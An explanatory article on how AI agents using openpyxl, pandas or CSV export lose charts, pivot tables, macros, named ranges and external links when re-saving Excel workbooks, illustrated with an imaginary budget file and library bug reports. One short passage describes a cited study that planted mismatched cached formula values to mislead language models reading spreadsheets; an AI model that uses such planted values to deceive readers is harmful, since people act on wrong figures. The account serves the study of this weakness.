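# How AI agents lose charts, pivot tables, macros and other workbook features when they re-save spreadsheets

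## What a workbook file contains and what happens when a program re-saves it

A workbook is a spreadsheet file that can contain charts, pivot tables, drop-down lists, colouring rules, macros and links to other files, as well as sheets of numbers. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running code and operating software, now edit workbooks for users. They often use openpyxl, an open-source Python library that reads and writes Excel files without Excel. The usual script loads the workbook, changes some cells and saves the result. The saved file may be missing a chart or drop-down list that the user didn't ask to change, and the user often gets no message about the loss.

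A round trip means loading a workbook into a program and saving it again, with or without an edit in between. Whether the workbook stays intact depends on how the file format divides its contents and how much of them the program can load and write back.

### The parts of an .xlsx file

Excel has saved workbooks as .xlsx files by default since its 2007 version. The format belongs to Office Open XML, which the standards body Ecma International first published in 2006 and which became an ISO standard in 2008. An .xlsx file is a ZIP archive, and changing its extension to .zip is usually enough to look inside, according to the Library of Congress's *XLSX Transitional (Office Open XML)*. The archive contains smaller files, known in the standard as parts. Most are in XML, a text format that wraps data in named tags.

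A content-type list, `[Content_Types].xml`, gives the type of every part, and relationship files, with names ending in `.rels`, record which part points to which. According to Ecma International's *Office Open XML Overview*, a program has to start with the relationship file for the whole archive and follow the links from there to the workbook part, then to each sheet, and then to the parts that sheet links to. A part that no relationship leads to is therefore useless, even if it is in the archive.

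Each sheet has its own part, in which every non-empty cell is a `c` element that can hold a formula (`f`) and a value (`v`). If the cell has a formula, the value is its most recent result, called the cached value, which lets programs that cannot calculate still show numbers. Text is usually stored in a separate table of shared strings, and the cell holds only the text's position in that table. The sheet's part also holds ordinary data validation (the rules behind drop-down lists and input limits) and conditional formatting, which colours or decorates cells according to their values. The standard's example of data validation, reproduced by docx4java, is a rule on cell A1 that warns the user unless the entry is a whole number greater than 0.

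Other features are spread over several parts. A sheet with a chart points to a drawing part, which sets the chart's position and points to the chart itself. A pivot table groups and totals rows of source data. Microsoft's *Structure of a SpreadsheetML document* lists three parts for it: the pivot table definition, the pivot cache definition and the pivot cache records. The first describes the layout, the second names the source and its fields, and the third stores a copy of the source data. The totals shown on the sheet are also stored as ordinary cells, so they can remain after the pivot table is lost.

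Macros, small programs written in Excel's language VBA, are stored in a separate part of the file, which has the extension .xlsm. The ISO standard does not cover VBA, but Microsoft has fully documented it, according to the Library of Congress.

### A budget file as an example

An imaginary workbook, `budget.xlsm`, has a sheet named Budget, a sheet named Lists with the permitted cost categories, and a sheet named Summary with a pivot table. The accompanying table shows what else the workbook contains and where Excel would typically keep each item.

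| Feature of `budget.xlsm` | Where it sits in the archive |
|---|---|
| Amounts and formulas on the sheet Budget | `xl/worksheets/sheet1.xml`, with text in `xl/sharedStrings.xml` |
| Chart of spending by category | `xl/charts/chart1.xml`, by way of `xl/drawings/drawing1.xml` |
| Pivot table on the sheet Summary | `xl/pivotTables/pivotTable1.xml`, plus two cache parts in `xl/pivotCache/` |
| Drop-down of cost categories, with its list on the sheet Lists | An extension list inside `sheet1.xml` |
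| Conditional format that draws a data bar behind each amount | A rule in `sheet1.xml`, with newer settings in an extension list |
| Named range `TravelCap`, which formulas use in place of a cell address | `xl/workbook.xml` |
| Link to exchange rates in another file, `rates.xlsx` | `xl/externalLinks/externalLink1.xml`, with a cached copy of the rates |
| Macro that prepares the monthly printout | `xl/vbaProject.bin` |

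The user asks an agent only to change cell C7, the travel budget, from 40,000 to 45,000. In a correct result, C7 contains the new number, formulas that depend on it show updated results, and everything else stays the same. The file is imaginary and nobody has run a test, so every statement about what happens to it is an illustration based on the relevant program's documentation and on reports about that program.

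### Extension lists

Two rows of the table mention extension lists, where much of the trouble starts. Excel kept gaining features after 2006, and adding new tags throughout the old structure would have made new files unreadable to older programs. The standard therefore reserves places, each under a tag named `extLst`, where later versions of Excel or other companies' software can store data that the original standard does not define. Each entry has an identifier that lets a program check whether it has code for that entry. According to Microsoft's *ExtensionList Class*, more than sixty kinds of element can have an extension list, including the workbook, a sheet, a single cell, a conditional formatting rule, a pivot cache and an external link.

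Future metadata was meant to let people with different versions of a program work on the same spreadsheet. The standard's text in docx4java's *futureMetadata (Future Metadata)* describes a version 1 program that opens a version 2 file, ignores the data it doesn't use, and still writes that data back.

Many Excel features now depend on this arrangement. Microsoft's *Excel (.xlsx) Extensions to the Office Open XML SpreadsheetML File Format* specifies what Excel has added, including sparklines (tiny charts inside a cell), slicers (buttons that filter a table), threaded comments and Python code in cells. Microsoft first released the specification in July 2009, and it had reached version 28.0 by April 2025. Some of these features also have their own parts in the file, so a program needs code to handle both the extension list and the extra part.

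The same specification repeats some features that the standard already had, including data validation and conditional formats with their data bars. Microsoft's *WorksheetExtension Class* shows that a sheet's extension list has been able to hold data validations since Office 2010. Microsoft's *WorkbookExtension Class* shows that the workbook's own list can hold additional named ranges and pivot caches. A sheet's drop-downs can therefore be stored in two places. A library that reads only the older place will load `budget.xlsm` without an error but miss its drop-down of cost categories, which is stored in the extension list.

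The ISO text in Microsoft's *Extension Class* requires a program to preserve any extension it has no code for and write it out in whole, as long as the thing it extends still exists. If the user deletes a sheet, for example, the sheet's extensions go too.

The general conditions for conformance are much looser. A program that reads the format must "not reject any conforming documents", in the words that Ecma International quotes, and a program that writes it must be able to produce conforming ones. Ecma International calls these requirements purely syntactic, and it recommends the format for programs with very narrow functions. A library could therefore read a workbook with a chart, write one without it, and still produce a valid file. The rule about preserving extensions would not protect the chart, because an ordinary chart is not in an extension list. So if a re-saved workbook opens without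 errors in Excel or passes a validator, that is very weak evidence that nothing is missing.

Discarding data can be justified in some cases. The format also has alternate content blocks, which store several versions of the same content so that an older program can pick one it can display. After an edit, that program writes only the versions it can write. If it kept the others, they would show the content as it was before the edit. Ecma International cites privacy as a reason not to keep them, because information the user believed deleted could remain in the file. Copying an extension exactly can also cause errors if it contains cell addresses. If an agent inserts a row above the budget lines, an exact copy of the old extension attaches the drop-down to the wrong cells. Microsoft's *2.2.1 SpreadsheetML Extensibility Elements* allows but does not require a program to correct such addresses,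 even inside an extension it does not recognise. None of this applies to the change in C7, which moves no cells.

### Two ways to save one changed cell

Most Python libraries of this kind rebuild the file. They work from an object model, the set of workbook elements that the library can represent in memory and therefore write back. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, describes coding agents as writing scripts that call such libraries, some of which present a file as a model of workbooks and cells. For `budget.xlsm` the process goes like this:

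1. The library opens the archive and reads the parts for which it has code.
2. It turns their contents into objects: a workbook, its sheets, their cells and styles.
3. The script changes one object, so that C7 holds 45,000.
4. The library writes a new archive. It generates the sheets, the content-type list and the relationship files from the objects in memory.

Step 4 writes the file from the objects created in step 2, so any feature that got no object is lost. A script loses the same features whether it changes one cell, changes ten thousand, or skips step 3 and saves the workbook unedited. One can therefore predict the loss, at least roughly, by comparing the file's contents with the object model, without considering the requested edit.

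A library can reduce this loss by copying a part of the file unchanged, without interpreting it. openpyxl can do this for macros through its `keep_vba` option. According to openpyxl's *Tutorial*, the option is off by default, and turning it on preserves the macros but does not let a script edit them. This partial support probably explains some of the confusion about what the library can do. *Back to the Future* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for spreadsheet creation, lists a lack of VBA support among openpyxl's limitations, along with missing Excel objects and no native way to perform pivot tasks. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds training tasks for agents that operate computers, states more precisely that openpyxl can read and preserve pivot tables but cannot create them. For a one-cell edit, the library only needs to preserve existing features, not create new ones.

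The rebuilding script is short, which helps explain its popularity. *EfficientSkill* (2026) reproduces a skill file, a set of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads before working on a type of file. Its standard procedure calls openpyxl's load function on `input.xlsx`, leaves a place for the edit, and calls the save function. The skill file also includes the instruction "Always preserve existing formatting." An agent can follow that instruction carefully while editing and still lose features on saving, because openpyxl writes only what its object model can represent, whatever the agent's instructions.

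The alternative is to change the affected parts and copy the others:

1. The program follows the relationship files to the part for the sheet Budget.
2. In that part it finds the element for C7 and replaces 40000 with 45000.
3. It deals with the cached results of formulas that depend on C7, by computing new ones or by marking the workbook for recalculation.
4. It writes a new archive with the changed part in it and copies every other part byte for byte.

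Here the macro, the pivot table, the chart and the link to `rates.xlsx` all survive, although the program has no code for them. The extension list in `sheet1.xml` also survives if the program changes only the one cell and does not regenerate the sheet around it. This is close to what the format's designers intended. Ecma International advertises that a program can accomplish many tasks "by parsing or modifying a small subset of the document", and lists the division into parts as one of the reasons. The method returned in 2025 and 2026, under the name direct XML editing, as a way to keep agents from losing workbook features.

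It requires more of whoever writes the edit. Step 3 is easy to forget, and without it the total under the travel line still shows the old sum in any program that cannot calculate. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created such a mismatch to attack language models. Excel recalculated a cell and showed 57,299, while a text extractor passed on the planted cached value of 92,874. An agent that leaves old results in a file can cause the same mismatch by accident. Rebuilding does not avoid the problem either, because openpyxl does not evaluate formulas and saves them without results.

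Adding something new by hand is even harder. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of business spreadsheet tasks, describes an agent that spent four steps inserting a chart directly into the archive. The agent wrote the chart part in the newer format for extended charts, added the relationship files and content types, and zipped everything. It confirmed that the archive was intact and contained the file, but never tested whether a program would recognise the chart. The evaluation found no chart objects. According to the benchmark's analysis, a nested doughnut chart, which openpyxl supports, could have earned partial credit. This failure involved creating a chart, so it doesn't show that changing a number directly in the archive is unreliable.

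*CUA-Gym* recommends duplicating the original file first and then opening and modifying the duplicate, because this preserves "metadata, print settings, and other invisible properties". This does preserve more than building a workbook from nothing. But if an agent modifies the duplicate by loading it into openpyxl and saving it, the library rebuilds it like any other file and drops the features outside its object model. The main benefit of duplicating is that the original still exists, which matters because openpyxl's save function overwrites an existing file without warning.

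### Dropped, flattened and altered features

A dropped feature is one that is in the input file but missing from the saved file. According to openpyxl's *Tutorial*, the library does not read every item in an Excel file, so shapes such as text boxes and arrows disappear when a script opens and saves the file.

When a feature is flattened, only its current appearance or values remain. If `budget.xlsm` loses the pivot table's three parts but keeps its cells, the Summary sheet looks right but will still show this month's totals next month. Formulas can be flattened too. openpyxl's `data_only` option loads cached results in place of formulas. Saving a workbook loaded this way replaces every formula with a fixed value, which is why *EfficientSkill* allows the option only for inspection.

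Agents also replace formulas and pivot tables with fixed values when they are instructed to. In *HybridCUA* (2026), the skill file for LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, directs the agent to write literal values instead of formulas because openpyxl would store a formula without its result. For pivot tables, it recommends computing the totals in Python and writing them to a static sheet, but only for tasks where nothing but the totals matters. For a real pivot table, it points to LibreOffice's own programming interface. Writing fixed values is defensible for a task that ends when someone checks the numbers, but harder to defend for a budget that people keep using.

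An altered feature is still in the workbook but looks or behaves differently. For example, the data bars in `budget.xlsm` have a basic rule stored in the original location and newer settings stored in an extension list. If a library keeps the rule but discards the extension list, the bars remain but appear in the older style. The drop-down that stays in place when its rows move is also altered.

How quickly people notice the damage has little to do with how serious it is. A missing chart leaves a visible gap on the sheet. A cell that has lost its drop-down list looks the same but accepts any text, so the first sign may be a misspelt category in a report weeks later. Formulas replaced by their values are even harder to notice, because the numbers are correct on the day of the edit and become wrong only when the inputs change.

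The user's chances of noticing a loss also depend on whether the software reports it. openpyxl prints a warning when it removes certain extensions, but in an agent's session the warning appears in a script's output, which the person who asked for the change may never see. Other losses, such as the default removal of macros and the disappearance of shapes, are reported only in the documentation. Some losses aren't specifically mentioned at all. The tutorial's general warning about unread items mentions only shapes by name, so the owner of a workbook with slicers has to guess whether they will be lost too.

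Sometimes the damage is obvious as soon as someone tries to open the file in Excel. In one example from the openpyxl tutorial, a script loads an .xlsm file with the default settings and saves it under another .xlsm name, and Excel then won't open the result. That would be irritating for the owner of `budget.xlsm`, but at least nobody would keep working in the damaged copy.

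## CSV export and pandas: saving the table without the workbook

Saving a workbook as CSV (comma-separated values) from Excel causes the most complete loss of workbook features. It is also the oldest way to lose them, and it doesn't require Python. CSV is a plain text format with one line per row and a comma between cells, and almost any program that handles data can read it.

### What a CSV file keeps

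According to Microsoft's *Excel formatting and features that are not transferred to other file formats*, a CSV file keeps only the active sheet's text and values, as its cells display them, including every row and every character in each cell. Formatting, graphics, objects and "other worksheet contents" disappear, and the euro sign becomes a question mark.

Excel saves what the cells display to a CSV file, so numbers can lose precision. If a cell holds 40,000.37 and its number format shows whole euros, the file will contain 40,000. A formula normally displays its result, so the file contains the result, not the formula. CSV files also don't record data types, so dates, long identifiers and codes with leading zeros can change when another program reads them.

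Microsoft doesn't name charts or drop-down lists individually in its entry for CSV, but it does in its entries for two other old formats, DIF (Data Interchange Format) and SYLK (which Excel can use to pass files to Microsoft's Multiplan spreadsheet). Both can hold more than an ordinary CSV export, because SYLK keeps formulas and DIF keeps them if the sheet is displaying them. Both still lose embedded charts, form controls, hyperlinks, data validation, conditional formatting and VBA code. They also flatten pivot tables, keeping only the data in the current view. SYLK flattens some formulas too, because Excel writes the calculated result in place of any formula that uses a function the format doesn't support. Microsoft doesn't mention named ranges or external links in any of these entries, but a single grid of text has no place to store them.

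Users who read the export instructions may not expect all these losses. Microsoft's *Save a workbook to text format (.txt or .csv)* highlights a caution only about formatting, though a more general sentence above it mentions that some data and features might not be saved.

Exporting to CSV under a new name leaves the original workbook unchanged. Data is lost if someone edits the CSV file, converts it back to .xlsx and replaces the original with it. The new file has the right extension and opens normally, but it contains only what the CSV file contained.

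### From a sheet to a data frame

pandas, an open-source Python library for data analysis, can cause much the same loss without the user ever seeing a CSV file. It works with data frames. A data frame is a table in memory with labelled rows and columns, in which each column has a data type. The function `read_excel` fills one from a workbook. For .xlsx and .xlsm files it uses openpyxl by default, and the pandas source code shows what happens:

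1. pandas opens the workbook through openpyxl in read-only mode, with cached results in place of formulas and without external links.
2. It picks one sheet, the first unless the script names another.
3. It takes the value of each cell and nothing else. An error such as `#REF!` becomes a missing value.
4. It removes empty rows at the end and pads short rows, so that the data form a rectangle.
5. It uses the first row as column labels, unless told otherwise, and infers a type for each column.

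After step 3, only a grid of values remains. Pandas doesn't load fonts, comments, validation rules or charts into the data frame, so it cannot write them back. If a script requests every sheet at once, pandas returns a separate data frame for each.

When a formula has no cached value, pandas treats it as a missing value. This can easily happen in a script that also uses openpyxl, which saves formulas without their results. If an agent edits the budget with openpyxl and then reads it with pandas to check the total, the total comes back blank even though its formula is intact. If the agent then fills in the blank with a number, it replaces the formula with a fixed value.

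### A plain write replaces the file

The shortest way to save a data frame is a call such as `df.to_excel("budget.xlsx")`. The data frame has no connection to the file it was read from, so this call doesn't put the table back into the original workbook. According to the pandas documentation, creating a writer with the name of an existing file overwrites that file, because the default mode is write. With openpyxl as the engine (the library that does the writing), pandas starts from an empty workbook, adds a sheet and fills its cells. The other engine for .xlsx files, XlsxWriter, cannot read or modify an existing file, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

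A plain pandas write keeps none of the old file's sheets or features, not even those openpyxl could have preserved, because openpyxl never loads the old file during this operation.

A pandas script that fails partway through saving can also destroy the original workbook. Pandas opens the file for writing as soon as the script creates the writer, before any cell has a value, and opening an existing file this way empties it.

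The defaults can also move the data. Unless the script sets `index=False`, pandas writes the row labels into an extra first column. A table in columns A to C moves to columns B to D, and the travel budget moves from C7 to D7. Pandas names the new sheet Sheet1 unless the script gives it another name.

### Appending and replacing sheets

pandas can also write to an existing workbook in append mode (`mode="a"`). The name suggests that pandas adds something at the end and leaves the rest alone. In fact it rebuilds the whole file through openpyxl, just as a script that uses openpyxl directly does. The current pandas documentation has a warning that any content the engine cannot represent "is silently lost", with macros, charts and images as examples. The warning is recent. In June 2026 the same page of the pandas documentation didn't have it.

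The warning is right about the mechanism, but its examples include features that current openpyxl versions keep. skills.sh's *xlsx* (2026), a published skill file for agents, lists charts, images, comments, data validation and conditional formatting among the features openpyxl keeps, and shapes, text boxes, slicers and form controls among those it drops. Macros survive if the script passes `keep_vba` through pandas to openpyxl.

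Formulas on the other sheets normally stay formulas, because append mode doesn't use `read_excel`'s settings, but they lose their cached results. If a script passes `data_only` to openpyxl in append mode, all of those formulas are replaced with their cached values.

If the workbook already has a sheet with the chosen name, the option `if_sheet_exists` determines what pandas does with it:

| Way of writing | The sheet that pandas writes to | The other sheets |
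|---|---|---|
| Plain write | New, with nothing from the old file | Gone |
| Append under an unused name | New | Kept, with the features openpyxl can represent |
| Append, `error` (the default) | pandas stops with an error and leaves the existing sheet's cells alone | As above |
| Append, `new` | The old sheet stays and pandas adds another under a different name | As above |
| Append, `replace` | New and empty before writing, with the old name and position | As above |
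| Append, `overlay` | The old sheet, with new values written over some cells | As above |

The documentation describes `replace` as deleting the contents of the sheet, but the source code deletes the sheet itself and creates another with the same name. This also removes the sheet's column widths, drop-downs, conditional formats and any charts. Formulas on other sheets that refer to it by name should find the new sheet, but their results will be right only if the new table has its values in the same cells.

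The default, `error`, preserves the existing sheet's cells but doesn't prevent a round trip of the whole file. Scripts usually create the writer in a Python `with` block, and pandas saves the workbook whenever that block ends, even if an error ends it.

`overlay` comes closest to making the requested change to C7. Writing a data frame that contains only the value 45,000, without labels and at the right position, changes only that cell. But if the script reads the whole sheet, changes one value and overlays the whole data frame, it replaces all the formulas in the table with fixed values. In both cases, saving rebuilds the file.

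### Damage to sheets the script did not change

In *keeping excel charts and figures by pandas*, the user stat0619 described a script that loaded a template workbook with openpyxl, attached it to a pandas writer and wrote a data frame to one tab, named Selection. The template had charts and figures, but the new file had none, even on the other tabs. They were lost because saving rewrites every sheet, including those the script didn't change. This is an older case, and a current version of openpyxl would probably keep many of those charts, but saving still rewrites every sheet.

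*"with pd.ExcelWriter" produces a corrupt Excel file in case of .xlsm extension* (maximrobi, 2021), a GitHub bug report, describes more damage from an even smaller edit. The user opened a macro workbook in append mode, and the code block contained only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. Afterwards the file wouldn't open. Changing its extension to .xlsx made the cell data readable again, but the macros were permanently lost.

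A pandas developer, twoertwein, explained in the same thread that pandas always writes the workbook back, "even if no changes are made". After saving, pandas also cuts off whatever remains of the old file, because the new one may be shorter, for example, twoertwein said, if the engine has dropped some features.

A second developer, rhshadrach, ran the script on Linux and got a file that opened but had no macro. With `keep_vba`, the macro survived that test. For maximrobi, the option at first produced the same corrupt file, and the problem went away only in January 2024, with newer versions of both libraries. In December 2021, twoertwein had suggested a note in the documentation, which took more than four years to appear. rhshadrach also supported a warning when the file is saved, which would reach more people than a note on a web page.

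maximrobi remembered seeing a warning about data validation in the same workbook too, but couldn't reproduce it. That would fit with openpyxl's habit of printing a message when it removes certain extensions. In `budget.xlsm` the same thing can happen when a script merely adds a sheet named Forecast. The save also regenerates the sheet Budget, without the drop-down of cost categories in its extension list. The script contains no line that refers to Budget, so someone reviewing it would have little reason to check there.

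### The example workbook after each route

Suppose a user exports the sheet Budget to CSV, changes 40,000 to 45,000 in the text and saves the result as a workbook again. Or suppose a script reads Budget into a data frame, changes the same value and writes the data frame over the original file, with `index=False` and the old sheet name. The results are almost the same:

| Feature of `budget.xlsm` | Result of either route |
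|---|---|
| Amounts on the sheet Budget | Kept; CSV has them as displayed, pandas at full precision |
| Formulas on the sheet Budget | Flattened to their results from before the edit |
| Sheets Lists and Summary | Dropped |
| Chart of spending by category | Dropped |
| Pivot table | Dropped together with its sheet |
| Drop-down of cost categories | Dropped; categories already entered stay as text |
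| Data bars | Dropped |
| Named range `TravelCap` | Dropped |
| Link to `rates.xlsx` | Dropped; converted amounts stay at the last stored rates |
| Macro for the monthly printout | Dropped |

Losing the formulas does the most harm here. The total under the travel line was computed when the travel budget was 40,000, and it is now a fixed number, so the sheet shows a travel budget of 45,000 and a total that is 5,000 too low. Excel can't correct the total by recalculating because the formula is gone.

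A more careful script would read all three sheets and write them to the new file. That keeps the category list and the figures on Summary, but the pivot table becomes ordinary cells.

Saving the budget as an .xlsm file from pandas might also leave its owner with a file that Excel can't open. pandas writes .xlsm files only through openpyxl, and AlejoB13C, a commenter in maximrobi's thread, found that a newly created openpyxl workbook saved with that extension was corrupt. If the script saves to `budget.xlsx` instead, the new file should open and won't overwrite the original.

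### When these routes are the right ones

CSV and pandas are still reasonable choices for working with data. Someone who wants to know which department overspent needs the values and doesn't need the data bars. Leaving everything else out of the data frame helps with reading, and reading alone doesn't change the workbook. skills.sh recommends pandas for analysis and bulk reads, but advises users of the pandas writer to "never use it to edit a workbook someone will keep working in".

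CSV suits large tables that go from one program to another. According to pandas' *What's new in 3.1.0* (2026), version 3.1.0, released in October, typically reads CSV files two to three times faster than version 3.0, even on a single processor core. By default, it also splits large local files between several cores.

A plain write is also fine for a new file, because there are no old features to lose. A pandas script that uses the XlsxWriter engine can add any feature XlsxWriter supports, including charts, drop-down lists, conditional formatting and named ranges. XlsxWriter stores 0 as the result of each formula and marks the file for recalculation, so Excel shows the right numbers on opening, but some other programs show zeros.

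## Up to 2016: macros, named ranges and external links in early openpyxl

XlsxWriter can't open an existing workbook, so a Python script that edits one usually relies on openpyxl. In *openpyxl*, Gazoni and Clark (2023) explain that the library exists because Python had no library that could read and write Office Open XML natively. They based its first version on PHPExcel, a spreadsheet library for the web programming language PHP. Volunteers maintain openpyxl in their spare time, and Gazoni and Clark warn that it may lack features users want.

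Macros, named ranges and external links were among the first features users complained about losing. openpyxl copies macros without reading them, but it turns named ranges and external links into objects and writes them out again.

### Macros and `keep_vba`

According to its change log, openpyxl could not keep macros until version 1.7.0, released in October 2013. To keep them, a script has to load the file with `load_workbook("budget.xlsm", keep_vba=True)`.

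According to openpyxl's source code, the option makes the reader copy the whole original archive into memory and attach the copy to the workbook object. On saving, the writer rebuilds the file as usual, then transfers the parts of the copy whose names match a short list.

The list covers the macro project, form control properties, ActiveX controls (interactive components such as buttons), custom menus, drawings in the old VML format, and pictures in the Windows EMF format. openpyxl doesn't use the rest of the copy, so a chart it can't represent disappears even though an intact version is in memory. Copying a part may not be enough to keep it working, since the skills.sh skill file lists form controls among the features openpyxl drops.

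An .xlsm file that a script loads without `keep_vba` and saves as .xlsm won't open in Excel, because its extension doesn't match the file type that openpyxl enters in the content-type list. The missing macro isn't the cause. openpyxl's tutorial gives two more examples that fail the same way, an ordinary .xlsx file saved as .xlsm, which never had a macro, and a macro-enabled template (.xltm) loaded with `keep_vba` on and saved as .xlsm, which still has its macro. Without `keep_vba`, openpyxl enters the type of a macro-free workbook, whatever name the script gives the file. That would also explain why maximrobi's damaged file became readable under the extension .xlsx.

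If the script loads `budget.xlsm` with default settings and saves it as `budget.xlsx` instead, the new file opens normally and the macro is missing.

In early versions, turning the option on often wasn't enough. According to the change log, version 2.2.4 (June 2015) fixed bugs that prevented scripts from using images while preserving macros and from editing files with ActiveX components. Version 2.3.1 (November 2015) fixed a bug that duplicated external links when a script edited a macro file. A year later, version 2.4.1 corrected the content type for macros and fixed a problem with macro files from LibreOffice.

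The error Freyer reports in *Openpyxl corrupts Excel \*.xlsm files if they contain worksheets that are copied* probably came from the duplicated links. Freyer used version 2.3.0 to load an .xlsm file with `keep_vba` on and save it unchanged. This worked with a normal file, but if someone had copied a sheet into the workbook from another one, Excel found "unreadable content" and offered to repair the file. Emptying openpyxl's list of external links before saving got rid of the error, but it also removes any link the workbook needs.

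A library that combines the two methods can duplicate a part by regenerating it and also copying the old version. The current writer avoids this for VML drawings by keeping a list of the ones it has rewritten and not copying them.

Turning on `keep_vba` for every file is unsafe. When the option is on, openpyxl adds a link to `vbaProject.bin` in the workbook's relationships without checking that the original file had one. megavolts reported an older fault with an .xlsx file in *Reopen failed after saving workboot open with keep_vba=True*. After one load and save with the option on, the archive no longer contained the shared strings in `xl/sharedStrings.xml`, and openpyxl couldn't load the file again. A script should turn the option on for .xlsm and .xltm files and leave it off for .xlsx.

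openpyxl also can't adapt a macro that it copies without reading. If a script renames the sheet Budget, a macro that looks for a sheet of that name will fail the next time someone runs it.

### Named ranges

Named ranges have no such option. openpyxl tried to load them early on, but its code allowed for too few kinds of name. A name can stand for a constant, a formula, a single cell or several ranges on different sheets, and openpyxl's *Defined Names* calls the concept "very loosely defined". Excel also creates its own names, beginning with `_xlnm.`, to store print areas, filter ranges and the rows to repeat on every printed page.

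Before version 2.4, openpyxl tried to treat every defined name as a range on one sheet, according to its maintainer, Charlie Clark. It couldn't resolve the names that Excel reserves for its own use, so it discarded them, at first silently. By November 2014 it printed a warning, "Discarded range with reserved name". Bristiel (2014) asked about the warning in *Range with reserved name*, a post to the project's mailing list, and Clark replied that openpyxl should probably pass such names through.

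Bristiel had also posted the line of code that selected the names to discard, and its pattern, `^[_xnlm.]`, was wrong. Square brackets match any one of the characters inside them, so openpyxl discarded every name that began with an underscore, a full stop or a lower-case x, n, l or m. In April 2015 a user who signed as Jay reported losing a range named `lsync_found`. Clark corrected the pattern that August, after a second user had confirmed the fix. In the example workbook, openpyxl would have kept `TravelCap` but discarded a name such as `mealCap`, and formulas that used `mealCap` would have shown the error `#NAME?`.

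The damage could spread through a whole workbook. In *UserWarning:Discarded range with reserved name & Corrupted saved Workbook*, ben_ceeme reported loading and saving a file with openpyxl 2.2.4. The new file was about 300 KB smaller, and Excel had to repair it. ben_ceeme traced wrong calculations in the workbook to `tR`, a name for one cell on the Depreciation sheet. The original file defined it as `Depreciation!$A1`, but openpyxl returned `$A`, without the row number. Excel's name manager showed `$A7`, probably because the row in `$A1` has no dollar sign and is therefore relative, so Excel adjusted it for the selected cell. The old openpyxl code could not represent a name with a relative row.

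Users disagreed with Clark about how much the discarded names mattered. In *"safe" reserved ranges are not read from workbooks*, Pelletier argued that losing the filter name stopped openpyxl from reading filters properly. Clark thought the name might not be strictly necessary, because the sheet already held the same information. In April 2016 another user, Thomas Nygårds, got the warning for a file that only openpyxl had written. The library had created the name and then discarded it on the next load.

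Clark rewrote the code for version 2.4, whose first test release came out that same month. The new code treated names as "just an assortment of constants", in Clark's words. According to the change log, it stopped openpyxl from corrupting workbooks because of defined names, including by discarding them. Scripts that deleted sheets could still cause problems. In openpyxl's *deleting sheet results in unreadable workbook*, a user deleted the empty sheets of a template and got a file that Excel could repair only by removing a named range, because some names remained after their sheets were deleted.

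*ANN: Openpyxl 3.1 released* (Clark, 2023) announced "improved support for defined names". Version 3.1 separates names that apply to the whole workbook from names that belong to one sheet. It also removed the method `get_named_range`, so scripts that call it now stop with an error.

An ordinary name such as `TravelCap` survives a plain round trip today. openpyxl keeps the text of its definition, along with its comment, hidden status and other attributes, and can write the text back without resolving it. It turns the names for print areas, repeated rows and ordinary filters into properties of the sheet, then generates new names from those properties on saving.

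openpyxl still loses some names. If a print area depends on another name or a formula, openpyxl skips it and prints a warning. When it loads a workbook, it also drops, without a warning, the sheet-level names in which Excel stores an advanced filter's criteria and output ranges.

The current code can also save sheet-level names with the wrong sheet number. Each of these names is stored with the number of its sheet. openpyxl counts every sheet when loading but skips chart sheets, which contain one chart and no cells, when saving. Jones (2026), in *Problem with saving sheet scoped defined names*, attached a workbook with a chart sheet first and a sheet with a named range second. Loading and saving it produced a file that caused an error in Excel. The code numbers print areas with the same counter, so the fault could also affect users who have never defined a name.

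### External links

In Excel, a formula that reads a cell from another file shows that file's path, for example `='C:\finance\[rates.xlsx]Sheet1'!$B$1`. The workbook file stores `'[1]Sheet1'!$B$1` instead, and openpyxl loads this stored version. The openpyxl report *Error getting the reference a cell in another Excel workbook* came from a user puzzled by this.

The 1 refers to the first entry in the list of external references in `xl/workbook.xml`. Excel follows that entry to `externalLink1.xml`, whose relationship file gives the path to the other workbook. The link part can also contain the other workbook's sheet names and cached cell data, as Microsoft's *ExternalBook Class* shows. The cached data lets the budget show converted amounts on a computer that doesn't have `rates.xlsx`.

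The order of the list matters because formulas identify each linked file only by its number. Suppose the budget had a second link, `[2]`, to a file with staff numbers. If a library wrote the two links in reverse order, the conversion formulas would read cells from the staff file. Excel might not show an error, since both files exist and the cell addresses are valid. Version 2.3.4 (March 2016) began to preserve the order because of the numerical indices, according to the change log.

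Keeping the cached data from external links takes time and memory. In May 2016, W G reported in *openpyxl external links too slow* that a 600 KB workbook took about 27 seconds to load. Clark replied that openpyxl's aim was "simply to preserve existing external links" when a script edits a file. Version 2.4.0, released that September, added the `keep_links` option, which is on by default. A script can turn it off if the cached copies are large.

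According to openpyxl's loading code, turning off `keep_links` empties the list of external references, so the saved file loses the paths to the linked workbooks as well as the cached data. The tutorial describes the option only as controlling whether openpyxl preserves the cached data. Formulas in the saved file still contain `[1]`, but the list has no first entry for Excel to look up. pandas turns the option off when it reads a workbook, which is harmless because `read_excel` never saves the file. A script that edits and saves a workbook with the same setting breaks every external link.

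Links can also break with `keep_links` on. A user reported on openpyxl's issue tracker that loading and saving a simple workbook, Book1, corrupted it even without any edits. One formula in Book1 read from another simple workbook, Book2. The user got the same result with versions 2.4, 3.0.3, 3.1.1 and 3.1.2. Excel could repair the file, but the formula then referred to `[RecoveredExternalLink1]`, and the user had to reconnect it to Book2 by hand.

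The cause was a change in Excel. When someone enters or edits a linked cell, newer versions store an alternative address for the other file, according to openpyxl's *external links corruption by new Excel*. The link's relationship file then has two entries, but openpyxl's link object can hold only one. An answer to the question *openpyxl workbook.save() corrupts simple xlsx workbook with external link* compares such a file before and after saving. The original listed `rId2` and then `rId1` as identifiers, and openpyxl kept only `rId2`. Changing the remaining identifier to `rId1` let the file open without an error, so Excel probably needed that identifier. The person who asked the question had run similar code for over a year before files began to break.

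In July 2024 the user nicoamaro wrote a fix that lets openpyxl save several entries, but version 3.1.5 didn't include it. When Schröder (2025) asked in *openpyxl deprecated?* whether anyone still developed the library, Clark answered that the project was active. In April 2026 Clark confirmed in the same thread that 3.1.5 was the current release.

Other spreadsheet software also mishandles external links. SheetJS's *External links not preserved when writing out xlsx* reports that the JavaScript library loses them, and a LibreOffice bug report describes altered link paths that stopped Excel from opening the file.

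Data connections are a separate feature that lets a workbook fetch data from a database or another outside source, and openpyxl has no option for keeping them. Barry Penner was still asking for support in February 2023, in the mailing-list thread *Using Excel's external data connection with openpyxl*. Clark had written earlier in the thread that he had no files with data connections and couldn't really test them.

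### The example workbook with different settings

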